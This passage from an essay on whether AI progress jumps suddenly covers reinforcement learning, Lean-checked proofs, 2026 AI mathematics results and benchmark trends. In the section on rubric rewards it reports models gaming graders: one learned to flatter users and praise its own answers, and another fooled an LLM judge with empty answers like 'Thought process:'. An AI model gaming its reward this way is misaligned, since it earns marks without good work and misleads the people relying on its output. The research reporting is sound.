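5. The training procedure makes the words in above-average attempts slightly more likely and those in below-average attempts slightly less likely. Then it moves on to the next question.

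Suppose the question is how many whole numbers divide 360 exactly. The answer is 24, and the model makes four attempts.

| Working | Answer | Reward | Reward minus average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factorises 360 as 2³ × 3² × 5, adds one to each exponent and multiplies: 4 × 3 × 2 | 24 | 1 | +0.5 |
| Finds the same factors but multiplies the exponents as they are: 3 × 2 × 1 | 6 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Lists the divisors one by one and misses two | 22 | 0 | −0.5 |
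| Divides 360 by 15 for no good reason | 24 | 1 | +0.5 |

The last attempt gets the same reward as the first, although its reasoning is nonsense. Dividing by 15 will rarely work over thousands of questions, so training will remove the habit. A subtler gap could survive if the reasoning still usually leads to the right answer.

If all four attempts fail, every number in the last column is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. The model has to be good enough to succeed sometimes before practice can improve it, which is one reason this kind of training had to wait for models that had already learned a lot from text. AlphaGo Zero did not have this problem, because one side wins every game of Go even when both play at random.

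### How Lean turns a proof into a pass or fail

Most research mathematics has no final number to compare with an answer key, so a proof checker tests the argument itself. Lean is the most popular proof checker among mathematicians, according to *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026).

A Lean file contains a statement and its proof, both written in a programming language. Each step of the proof must follow from the axioms, a definition or an earlier theorem. A small trusted program called the kernel checks every step (Breitner 2026, *Riemann con leche*), and one bad step makes the whole proof fail. But Lean lets people write "sorry" in place of an unfinished proof. Abramov (2025) shows in *The Math Is Haunted* that Lean accepts this for any statement, so a proper check also confirms that the final theorem depends only on standard axioms.

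The Riemann hypothesis is a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. It holds that if the zeta function is zero at a complex number *s*, and *s* is neither 1 nor a negative even number, then the real part of *s* is 1/2. Stating this takes two lines of Lean, and the proof released in November 2026 is 17 million lines long. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that one checker checked the proof in just over three minutes on 64 processor threads and another took 28 minutes on 80.

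A kernel can have bugs, and Breitner says AI models became very good at finding them in 2026. Lean's developers responded with checkers that come with their own proof of correctness. The more common risk is that the statement is wrong. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false, because Lean counts zero as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. A person still has to check that the statement means what it should. For the Riemann hypothesis, experts had vetted the statement beforehand, and the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) confirmed both the statement and the proof within a day.

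Models can also train on formal proofs. Unlike training on final answers, this doesn't require questions that somebody has already solved. A model can practise on statements that nobody has ever proved, because a proof checker gives an exact verdict on each attempt, much as the score does at the end of a game of Go.

Checking a finished proof, by contrast, need not involve any training. It shows whether a result is right, however the model found it. OpenAI solved a famous problem about the Navier–Stokes equations in September 2026. According to OpenAI's account in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (Willison, 2026), its AI agents took about 88 hours to find the proof. Translating the proof into Lean and checking it took another 17 hours. A Lean proof is excellent evidence that a theorem is true, but it doesn't show that the model learned its mathematics from Lean.

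### From Olympiad problems to the Riemann hypothesis

The International Mathematical Olympiad is a yearly contest for school students, with six problems worth seven points each. In 2024, DeepMind's AlphaProof, which had trained on formal proofs in Lean, and AlphaGeometry 2 together solved four of the six. Their 28 points would have earned a silver medal, but people had to translate the problems into formal language first, and the system spent up to three days on some of them. In 2025, models from DeepMind and OpenAI solved five problems in ordinary language within the contest's time limit, enough for a gold medal. In July 2026, Huawei and Xiaohongshu announced perfect scores, according to AFP's *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest*.

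For FrontierMath, a harder test, the research group Epoch AI had mathematicians write hundreds of new problems and kept most of them private. When it launched in November 2024, the best models solved under 2%. A month later, OpenAI reported 25% for its o3 model. Epoch AI then added a research-level set called Tier 4, on which the record was 31% in January 2026. By September, AI had solved every Tier 4 problem at least once, as 量子位's *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026) reports, and Epoch AI declared the set saturated. That result pools many attempts, so it doesn't show that any one model could solve them all in a single try.

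AI's record on open problems is more recent. In January 2026, the mathematician Daniel Litt judged that models were at "about the level of a contest problem", according to The Algorithmic Bridge. On May 20, OpenAI announced that one of its models had disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how often the same distance can occur among points in a plane. Quanta Magazine calls this the first historically significant proof from an AI model.

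In August, OpenAI's model Astra solved ten major open problems. The company had also tried others without success, and it had not solved any of the Millennium Prize Problems, which carry a reward of a million dollars each (thezvi, in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, quotes an OpenAI researcher on this). Then the pace picked up:

- **September 4:** Anthropic completed a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. People had proved the theorem in the 1990s, but it was the last item on a 20-year-old list of 100 theorems to formalise, according to Xena's *FLT* (2026).
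- **September 8:** OpenAI released its Navier–Stokes proof, which shows that the equations for fluid motion can break down in finite time.
- **October 6:** OpenAI released hundreds of results at once. They included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, describes. It implies that for many optimisation problems, even slightly better approximations than the standard method provides are out of reach of any fast algorithm, unless P = NP.
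- **November 20:** Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with the company's model Claude.
- **November 23:** Anthropic and OpenAI each proved that VP ≠ VNP, as Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, relates. This is an algebraic relative of P ≠ NP, the still unproved conjecture that some problems are easy to check but hard to solve.

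### Did AI jump, or climb quickly past human mathematicians?

The test scores look more like fast, continuous progress than a sudden jump. At the Olympiad, the best AI systems solved four problems, then five, then six. These counts understate the gain from 2024 to 2025, because the later models needed no translation and much less time. Still, each year's result was a plausible next step from the last.

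Epoch AI also combines many tests into a single index of ability. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra scored 166, against 164 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and 162 for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-5, from August 2025, scored 150, so the best score rose by about 16 points in a little over a year. At that rate, Astra's four-point lead over Sol equals about three months of progress. Astra's overall lead was small, but it set a record of 170 on the mathematics version of the index.

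Records in mathematics itself look completely different. Mathematicians have long tried to prove that a larger share of the zeta function's zeros obey the Riemann hypothesis. Anthropic reported in August that Claude had raised the proven share from 41.6% to 67.2%. Brian Conrey had got it past 40% in 1989, so people had added at most 1.6 percentage points in the 37 years since. At that rate, Claude's gain equals

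25.6 ÷ (1.6 ÷ 37) ≈ 590 years of progress

There was a similar result for multiplying two large grids of numbers. For grids with *n* rows and *n* columns, the number of steps grows as *n* to some power, and that exponent fell by less than 0.005 between 1990 and 2024, to about 2.371. One of OpenAI's October results lowered it to 2.25, a drop that would have taken more than 800 years at the 1990–2024 rate.

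Both are large jumps by AI Impacts' definition. The exact figures mean little because the earlier rates of progress were so close to zero, as in the flat stretch of the protein contests. But people had worked hard on both numbers for decades, and even if the share of zeros had been rising ten times as fast, Claude's gain would still have equalled about sixty years of progress.

However, mathematical knowledge can jump even if AI's ability improves steadily. People have already solved most of the problems they can solve comfortably, so most open problems are at or beyond the limits of mathematicians' ability. A model that is weaker than good mathematicians can improve for years and prove hardly anything new. Soon after it surpasses them, it may solve hundreds of problems that were slightly too hard for them.

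I think this explains much of the record in 2026, but perhaps not all of it. OpenAI said it had seen a "step change in performance" in the internal model it used on Navier–Stokes. A company's description of its own model is weak evidence, but it fits the timing, since OpenAI went from no Millennium problems in August to one in early September. Conover (2026) reports in *AI may have solved one of math's biggest puzzles, raising controversy* that OpenAI had also put thousands of agents on the question, so more computing may account for some of the difference.

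The record for formalisation, which means translating existing proofs into a language like Lean, has more intermediate steps, several of which Hales lists. In January 2026, an AI system produced 130,000 lines of formalised topology in two weeks. In March, a project on sphere packing produced about 500,000 lines. Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem came to 13 million lines in 11 days, about 127 times January's daily output, or seven doublings in eight months. Some of the increase must come from more agents and wordier code, since editing later cut the sphere-packing proof to about 200,000 lines.

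The Riemann hypothesis was solved much sooner than most people expected. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) recounts that Terence Tao had recently suggested 2050 for an AI-assisted proof. Skilled forecasters gave a 10% chance that anyone would solve another Millennium problem by the end of 2026. After Claude's result in August, the number theorist James Maynard saw "no pathway" from its methods to the hypothesis itself, according to TechSpot.

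*The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026) mentions that, before the final proof, AI had already lowered the limit on how far the zeros in question can lie from the line where the hypothesis puts them, from 1/2 to 3/8. Mathematicians are also still checking a 900-page draft proof that Alessandro Maria Masullo wrote without AI and had shared with others months before. If it holds up, AI beat an unaided mathematician to the most famous problem in the subject by very little, rather than by decades. The date a famous problem is solved is a poor measure of AI progress, because it also depends on whether that problem turns out to be within reach.

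### A crowded field that still moved suddenly

Like Go, mathematics has a precise objective and answers that can be checked quickly. In 2025, Karpathy listed mathematics and code among the checkable tasks where AI might surpass top experts. Mathematics only partly meets the condition of having a fixed public benchmark. FrontierMath's problems are mostly private, and within two years it stopped being informative about the top models. Famous open problems are public and nobody can make them easier, but each can be solved only once. Burnham's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* presents Epoch AI's newest test, which consists of 68 Erdős problems that were open in August 2026 and sets a fixed budget for each attempt.

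Investment does not fit the pattern at all. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were among the best-funded AI developers before their models proved anything important. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) reports that mathematicians were already leaving universities for these companies and for start-ups such as Harmonic and Axiom Math. Mathematics is also one of the oldest research fields.

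The systems were also largely general-purpose. OpenAI said that its unit distance proof came from a new general reasoning model rather than one designed for mathematics (Slashdot's *OpenAI Claims It Solved an 80-Year-Old Math Problem* (2026)). *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reports that most of the October results took a single prompt to a single agent. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* says that the average result used as much computing as roughly three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, which anyone can subscribe to. Building the model was the expensive part, and OpenAI would have wanted a better general model anyway.

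A gradualist could reply that the relevant field was smaller than this suggests. Before 2026, few people were using large numbers of AI agents on famous open problems, and formalisation used to be slow work done by a few enthusiasts. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, took around 20 work-years. But this reply defines the field after the fact. In 2024, AI mathematics would not have looked small or neglected, because the world's richest AI companies were already competing in it.

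Heavy investment seems to keep competitors close together, even if it may not prevent a sudden advance over past results. Nobody was anywhere near DeepMind in Go, but two companies proved VP ≠ VNP on the same day. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University were working on Navier–Stokes with AI when OpenAI released its proof. Three computer scientists rushed to release their own milestone as the proof of the Unique Games Conjecture approached, according to Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026).

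Some of these near-ties were not independent. OpenAI said that rumours of two solved Millennium problems had helped motivate its own attempt, and Buckmaster says OpenAI sent its first prompt after hearing about his work. Knowing that a problem is solvable is a big help in deciding where to use computing power. But copying a rival's choice of problem only works if the company's own models are good enough to solve it.

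Mathematics also had something like the protein archive in Mathlib, the main library for Lean. Over 700 people have contributed to it, and it contains nearly 300,000 theorems in 2.5 million lines. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis builds directly on it. As with protein structures, the advance drew on years of work by people with other aims.

Mathematics therefore counts against the claim that sudden advances need a small field. A large company can spend for years on general ability, then apply the resulting model to a particular subject at little extra cost. Even a subject with hundreds of years of work behind it may then change within months. The heavy spending seems to have evened out the growth of the models' test scores and the gaps between companies, but not progress within each subject.

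### What a proof checker leaves out

A checker can confirm that a proof establishes its statement, but not that the statement was the one people cared about. Hales describes OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result as a breakdown "with forcing", meaning that an outside force acts on the fluid. Howlett reports in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?* that the proof seems eligible for the prize, but only through a controversial loophole. In November, Alpöge and Buckmaster announced a stronger solution.

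Written papers and their formal versions can also differ. Of the 290 results in OpenAI's October release that came with Lean code, Xena found about 38 where the code did not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had never claimed that the code did. One paper claims to settle a question in algebra that had been open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary.

Choosing good questions is a large part of a mathematician's work. Lauren Williams of Harvard told The Washington Post (2026) that people wrongly imagine mathematicians taking conjectures out of a box and trying to prove them. No program can check whether a question is interesting the way Lean can check a proof, so models can't practise this skill directly. Some evidence suggests they have it anyway. Claude found its August result during a failed attempt at the Riemann hypothesis, and Andrew Sutherland of MIT said this showed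 more than an ability to solve "specific problems that are fed into it" (Axios, *AI is changing math*, 2026).

Mathematicians also want to understand why a theorem is true. Andrew Blumberg of Columbia University, quoted in Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea*, asks whether anyone would care about a stone tablet that said only that cancer can be cured. The day after OpenAI's October release, Aaronson wrote that almost nobody had understood any of the proofs yet. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the Unique Games Conjecture for years, found the paper on it impossible to read without AI help. The paper mentioned earlier work without explaining why that work applied, and it scattered its central claims across many pages. Moshkovitz still suspected there might be a more natural proof.

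## General-purpose language models: which of the properties they have

A proof checker can verify only a small part of what people want a general AI system to do. General capability means that one system can do many different, loosely specified tasks, such as planning a product launch, advising a tenant about a lease or deciding which experiment is worth running. Language models are the closest thing to such a system so far. They have the first three of the four properties only in part and lack the fourth, a small field.

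### An exact objective that stands in for the real one

The first stage of a language model's training, called pre-training, has an exact objective. The model reads part of a text and gives every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) a probability. Its error, known as the loss, is

loss = −log₂(probability given to the token that actually came next)

The loss is 2 bits if the model gave the correct next token a probability of 1/4, and 1 bit if the probability was 1/2. Scoring a guess takes almost no computation, and any text can be used for this because the correct answer is the token that comes next in it.

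But people build language models to be useful, and better prediction doesn't always make a model more useful, since a model also lowers its loss by learning to reproduce people's mistakes. Usefulness itself has no agreed score. *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) compares the problem to rating footballers. Running speed has proper units, but a player who runs 10% faster is not 10% better at football, and no natural scale measures how far Zinedine Zidane was above an average professional. A higher test score usually means a better model, but it doesn't show how much better, and measuring a jump requires knowing that.

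Likewise, only some tasks can be checked automatically. A program can run code or compare a number with an answer key, but a new research direction may take years to produce results, and experts may still disagree about whether it succeeded. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* notes that most jobs involve dealing with other people and have measures of success that no program can score.

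Benchmarks for language models are mostly public but don't stay useful for long. Epoch AI introduced its combined index in 2025 because models were scoring near the maximum on individual tests. The quality of benchmarks is also a problem. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that when Epoch AI reviewed eight benchmarks in October 2026, it verified one, found three flawed and lacked the information to judge the other four.

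The field is among the best funded in the history of technology. According to press tallies in February 2026, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft planned roughly $650 billion of capital spending for the year, most of it on data centres for AI. That is more than six times what the whole self-driving industry had spent by 2022. If sudden jumps require a small field, general capability should be one of the areas least likely to have one.

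### How Epoch AI and METR measure progress

The Epoch Capabilities Index puts models on one scale even if they never took the same test. It uses at least four benchmark scores for each model and assumes that

score = σ(α × (*C* − *D*))

where *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, α is how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones, and σ is an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 1. Suppose α is 1. A model that scores 50% is then exactly level with the benchmark, one that scores 27% is a unit below it, and one that scores 88% is two units above. A computer searches for the values of *C*, *D* and α that best fit all the scores together, much as Elo ratings come from many games between different opponents. Epoch AI then stretches the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, gets 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, gets 150.

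The first reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, appeared in September 2024. Epoch AI finds that the best score among reasoning models has risen by 14 points a year, compared with about 6 points a year among other models between March 2023 and February 2025. In October 2026 Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra shared the top score of 169, close to the 167 expected from the trend up to June. The comparison is loose because Epoch AI re-estimates old scores as results come in, and Astra's score was 166 at first. Epoch AI also changed its statistical method in 2026 (Barry, 2026, *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*).

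METR measures the difficulty of a task by how long it takes a person. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, introduced the measure, which works like this:

1. METR pays skilled professionals to do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and times them.
2. An AI agent tries each task, typically six times, and a program scores the results.
3. METR fits an S-shaped curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the time a person needs.
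4. The task length at which the curve crosses 50% is the agent's time horizon.

GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, but it did not succeed half the time on every task of about that length. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A two-hour horizon also does not mean that the agent can work alone for two hours.

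METR (2026) estimated in January that the best horizon had doubled every 196.5 days since the record began in 2019, and every 130.8 days from 2023 onwards. The first rate multiplies the horizon by about 3.6 a year and the second by about 7.

These growth rates are more reliable than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis allowing for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. But Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take them two minutes, so steady improvement moves a model's horizon through that range quickly. Leading models crossed most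 of the range in 2023 and 2024, which probably made progress look faster than it was. Keeping up the same doubling time has been harder since then.

### Did progress speed up in 2024?

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of progress and tested how well each predicted later data. On three measures (the index, METR's horizon and a set of mathematics tests), two lines fit best, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. The line for reasoning models started higher and rose two to three times as fast. The fourth measure, WeirdML, showed no change. It allows models only five attempts at writing working code and no outside tools, and it has only about a year of data from before reasoning models.

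The timing of the speed-ups does not perfectly match the release of reasoning models. In an earlier analysis, Epoch AI dated a 90% speed-up in the index to April 2024, five months before the first reasoning model came out, and a 40% speed-up in METR's time horizon to October 2024.

Lewis suspects that some of the change comes from the tests. People design benchmarks to tell current models apart, so when companies work on reasoning, new benchmarks tend to test reasoning. Two measures that share this bias can agree without either being right about general capability. Epoch AI similarly concedes that all three measures that show a speed-up lean towards programming and mathematics, where training against a checker works best. The speed-up in those subjects looks real, but it is much less certain how far it extends to other work.

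Progress may have sped up again since then. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the company's recent progress has been about twice as fast as in 2024–25.

### Was any release a jump?

The table applies the usual formula to four releases that stood out. For the index, it uses a rate of progress of 6.4 points a year before o1 and 14 points a year after. The first rate is the slope of Epoch AI's fitted line for models without reasoning. For METR's horizon, the table uses a doubling time of 131 days.

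| Release | Compared with | Gain | Progress at the earlier rate | Time elapsed | Jump |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 (December 2024) | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | 12.7 points | 24 months | 6 months | 18 months |
| o3 (April 2025) | Gemini 2.5 Pro (March 2025) | 2.4 points | 2.1 months | 0.5 months | 1.6 months |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | o3-pro (June 2025) | 2.5 points | 2.1 months | 1.9 months | almost none |
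| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 5 to 12 hours | 5.4 months | 2.5 months | 3 months |

The largest jump came with reasoning models and equaled about a year and a half of progress at the earlier rate. It is 1.3 years if we compare o1 with the fitted line instead of with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was slightly below the line. Both figures are far smaller than the roughly ten years in Go. Progress continued at a faster rate afterward, so the change was mostly an increase in the rate of progress, with a small jump at the start.

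Before writing *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) had thought a larger jump was possible because companies were greatly expanding reinforcement learning, and had seen reasonable arguments that the horizon might reach eight hours by August 2025. Progress was somewhat faster than before, but there were no very large jumps.

The figure for Opus 4.6 is very uncertain because METR's tests had too few tasks that the model couldn't do. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives its horizon as about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. That interval covers anything from no jump to a jump of nearly 14 months. By May 2026 METR was warning that any measurement above 16 hours was unreliable.

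GPT-4 may have been a larger jump than o1, but the record does not go back far enough to be sure. GPT-4, released in March 2023, scored 126 on the index, about 13 points above the version of GPT-3.5 Turbo that OpenAI released that June. That gap equals two years of progress at the rate that followed. GPT-4 then had the highest score for almost a year, the longest run in the history of the index according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). The model that passed it scored 0.3 points higher.

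The choice of scale matters here as well. Lewis points out that the step from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 was larger in hours than all progress in AI up to Opus 4.5. The same step was an unremarkable few months of progress when measured in doublings. Doublings are the better choice because an exponential curve fitted METR's record up to 2025 much better than a straight line did, but each doubling may not be an equal step in ability.

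Averaging over dozens of tests also smooths out jumps in particular skills that come at different times. This isn't a serious problem when looking for a broad jump, which would raise most of the scores at once. Saturated benchmarks are a bigger worry. If a new model got nearly everything right on every test, its score would show that it was better than the old models but little about how much better, as happened with the easier proteins in 2020.

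### Emergent abilities and all-or-nothing scoring

Before reasoning models, researchers noticed that some skills seemed to appear suddenly as models grew. Jason Wei and colleagues collected examples in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022). They called an ability emergent if smaller models lacked it and larger ones had it, so that extrapolating from the smaller models' results could not have predicted it. On a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication, versions of GPT-3 with fewer than 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) scored close to zero, and scores rose sharply at that size.

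Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that over 92% of the emergent abilities reported on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, involved one of two scoring rules. One gives credit only if the model's answer matches the right one exactly, and the other only if the model rates the right option highest. When they rescored GPT-3's arithmetic by how many digits were wrong, performance improved smoothly with model size. They also made ordinary image-recognition networks appear to gain abilities suddenly just by scoring them more harshly.

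A task with 20 steps shows how this happens. Suppose that a single wrong step ruins the result and that mistakes are independent. If a model gets each step right with probability *p*, it completes the task with probability *p*²⁰. Let *p* rise by five percentage points a year:

| Year | Accuracy per step | Success on the whole task |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 0.1% |
| 2 | 75% | 0.3% |
| 3 | 80% | 1.2% |
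| 4 | 85% | 3.9% |
| 5 | 90% | 12.2% |
| 6 | 95% | 35.8% |

Success on the whole task rose by about 3 points a year over the first five years and then by almost 24 points in the sixth. By the formula for a jump, the sixth-year rise was nearly seven years ahead of trend. Accuracy per step stayed exactly on trend throughout.

The same arithmetic helps explain why METR's horizon grows exponentially. A model that is 99% accurate on each step has an even chance of completing 69 steps, and one that is 99.5% accurate has an even chance of completing 138. Every time the error rate halves, the horizon roughly doubles. This calculation is too simple, because real agents can notice and fix some of their mistakes, but it shows how ordinary improvements in reliability can produce large gains on long tasks.

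Something like this probably happened with *Slay the Spire*, a video game in which losing one fight ends the run. Mantell and Stewart report that in six months the best models went from struggling to win at all to winning over 90% of runs at the basic difficulty. If a run were 20 equally hard fights, raising the chance of surviving each one from 90% to 99.5% would raise the win rate from 12% to 90%. At the hardest difficulty, the best model wins only 20% of runs, compared with about 85% for top human players.

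Schaeffer and colleagues showed that many sudden gains would have been visible earlier on a finer scale, and Wei and colleagues had themselves warned that exact-match scoring could disguise gradual improvement. The sudden gains can still matter in practice. A customer who needs all 20 steps done gets little from a model that manages 19, so a company might have no use for a model one year and rely on its successor the next. The dispute is mostly about how much warning people would get. Gradual progress gives warning only if somebody measures it and knows how many steps the valuable task has, which is easier for arithmetic than for running a business.

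Scoring does not explain every sudden jump. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du et al., 2024) compared models by their pre-training loss instead of their size. On several tests, scores stayed at the level of guessing until the loss fell below a threshold and then began to climb, even with smoother scoring. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (Snell et al., 2024) gives a partial way to predict such jumps. Extra training on a task makes the ability appear in weaker models, and Snell and colleagues could use this to predict when it would appear without the extra training, in models that took up to four times as much computing.

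All of this concerns jumps as models get larger, and how sudden those jumps are over time depends on how quickly companies increase model size. If they did so gradually, even a sharp threshold in size could look like a few years of steady improvement. But a company that trained a model a hundred times larger than the previous one could pass many thresholds at once.

### Does practice on checkable tasks carry over?

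If training against a checker also improved work that no program can check, the patchy verification described above would matter much less. Huan and colleagues tested something close to this in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025). They compared more than 20 publicly available reasoning models and found that most models that did well in mathematics had not improved much in other areas. They then trained versions of Qwen3-14B on mathematics alone. Those trained by reinforcement learning also improved in other areas, while those trained to imitate worked solutions often lost general abilities.

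That is good evidence that practice on mathematics can carry over to other areas. But most of those areas, such as science questions and coding, also had checkable answers, so the experiment provides little evidence about judgment.

Language models did less well on tests of judgment in 2026. Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks from its own work, with about as much background as a new employee would get and one attempt at each. No model reliably met Epoch's standards. The best did well at coding and data analysis but fell short at designing informative experiments and interpreting the results.

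METR found a similar gap that November, when it added longer and more open-ended tasks to its tests (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of coverage by MIT Technology Review, reports that models had to design new tests of AI for METR's staff, who considered none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

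Even in software, code can pass automated tests without being ready to use. In 2025, METR had Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempt 18 real programming tasks. Its code passed the projects' own tests 38% of the time, but none of the work that METR reviewed was ready to use, because of problems such as missing documentation and untidy code.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, tries to measure the gap using figures that OpenAI and Google have published about their own staff's work. For tasks that models complete 80% of the time, horizons extrapolated from METR's data are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Those ratios equal a little over five doublings, or nearly two years of progress at METR's recent rate. Part of the gap may come from who is timed, since METR's testers don't know the project and take longer than an employee would. Naam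 also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolation did. If that continues, the lag on messy work will keep growing instead of staying at about two years.

### Rewards from rubrics and model graders

Companies can also try to make an uncheckable task checkable, for example by writing a rubric, a list of things a good answer should do, and having a second model mark each item. The reward is the share of the available points that the answer earns. A rubric for a question about chest pain might give 10 points for telling the patient to call an ambulance, 5 for asking when the pain began and 2 for avoiding jargon. An answer that did only the last two would get a reward of 7 out of 17, or about 0.41.

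In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), Gunjal and colleagues trained a small model on about 20,000 medical questions, each with its own rubric for grading answers. At best, it scored about 30% higher on HealthBench, a test of medical advice, than a model trained on a grader's overall rating of each answer. But HealthBench also uses a model to grade answers against rubrics, which doctors wrote. The result therefore shows that a model can learn to satisfy rubrics it has not seen before, but is only indirect evidence that its advice is better for patients.

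Huang and colleagues used more than 10,000 rubrics in *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors* (2025), mainly to improve writing and conversation. With just over 5,000 training examples, their 30-billion-parameter model gained 5.2 percentage points on open-ended tests. It also learned to open with compliments to the user and to praise its own answers because the grader scored such responses higher, so the researchers had to add rules against this. They also found that rubrics for creativity and rubrics for following instructions conflicted when used together in training.

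A grader can fail much more crudely. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao et al., 2025) describes a training run that collapsed because the model had stopped answering the questions. It wrote only an opening phrase such as "Thought process:", and the grader often marked this as right, even though it had the correct answer to compare it with. Several leading models made the same mistake when used as graders, sometimes accepting a single colon as an answer. Once someone had noticed the problem, training a grader on examples of such empty answers largely solved it.

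In Go, a program can score well only by winning. A model trained on another model's opinion learns to produce whatever earns a high mark, and the more it is optimized for those marks, the more likely it is to earn them with something other than good work. Rubrics therefore extend practice to new tasks but provide a weaker version of the first property, and progress that relies on them may need people to keep finding and fixing their flaws.

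### How little a long attempt teaches

Even a perfect checker gives very little information about a long task. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, estimated how little in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), published by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. In pre-training, a model gets new information from every token. Choosing one from a vocabulary of 100,000 takes about 16 bits, but a well-trained model can already guess much of that, so each token leaves about 3 bits to learn from.

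In reinforcement learning on a pass-or-fail task, the model learns only whether the whole attempt succeeded. The result provides 1 bit of information if success and failure are equally likely, and less otherwise. If the model succeeds 99% of the time, the result provides about 0.08 bits on average.

| Training | Tokens per result | Bits per token, at most |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting the next token, late in pre-training | 1 | about 3 |
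| Reinforcement learning on hard reasoning problems | 10,000 | 0.0001 |
| Reinforcement learning on software tasks that take people 1.5 hours | 1,000,000 | 0.000001 |

On these figures, a long software task yields around a millionth as much information per token as pre-training. The token counts are Ord's rough estimates, because companies seldom publish them. Information per token falls further as tasks get longer, because even a month-long project would end in a single pass or fail.

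The result of a game gave AlphaGo Zero at most 1 bit of information too, but the tree search also gave the network a better set of move probabilities to imitate at every turn. Language models have no equally dependable source of guidance for each step of an open-ended task. A rubric with ten separate items helps a little, by raising the limit from 1 bit to 10.

Ord cautions that these are upper limits, and that a model may not absorb everything that pre-training offers. Some bits are also far more useful than others, as knowing whether a proof worked is more useful than knowing how a stranger worded a comment online. Reinforcement learning has clearly produced large gains in mathematics and programming despite its low limit.

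Ord's best guess is that reinforcement learning improves models less broadly than pre-training does. Pre-training taught models about thousands of subjects that nobody had singled out, so a better score on one test usually meant improvement on others. Reinforcement learning can push a model past human level in the areas a company chooses, as it did in Go, but may do much less for everything else. If so, spending more on it would be more likely to produce separate advances in subjects where answers can be checked reliably than a broad jump.

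The weak results on judgment in 2026 fit this guess, but models have improved at it. According to Newsroom America, METR rated the best models "clearly below the bar" at designing tests in late 2025 and newer ones such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" a year later. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such tasks to remain difficult to establish, so a jump in judgment could go on for some time before anyone could measure it.

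## AI research itself: whether it would behave like Go

In the 2021 discussion about AlphaGo, Christiano conceded to Yudkowsky that if AI systems improving AI turned out to be like AlphaZero, "it would happen extremely fast". He didn't expect that, because he thought big jumps become rarer as a technology attracts more money and people. He guessed that the time an AI system would need to improve itself to far beyond human level would halve with each year's systems. At that rate, a system that needs two years would arrive about 13 years before one that needs two hours.

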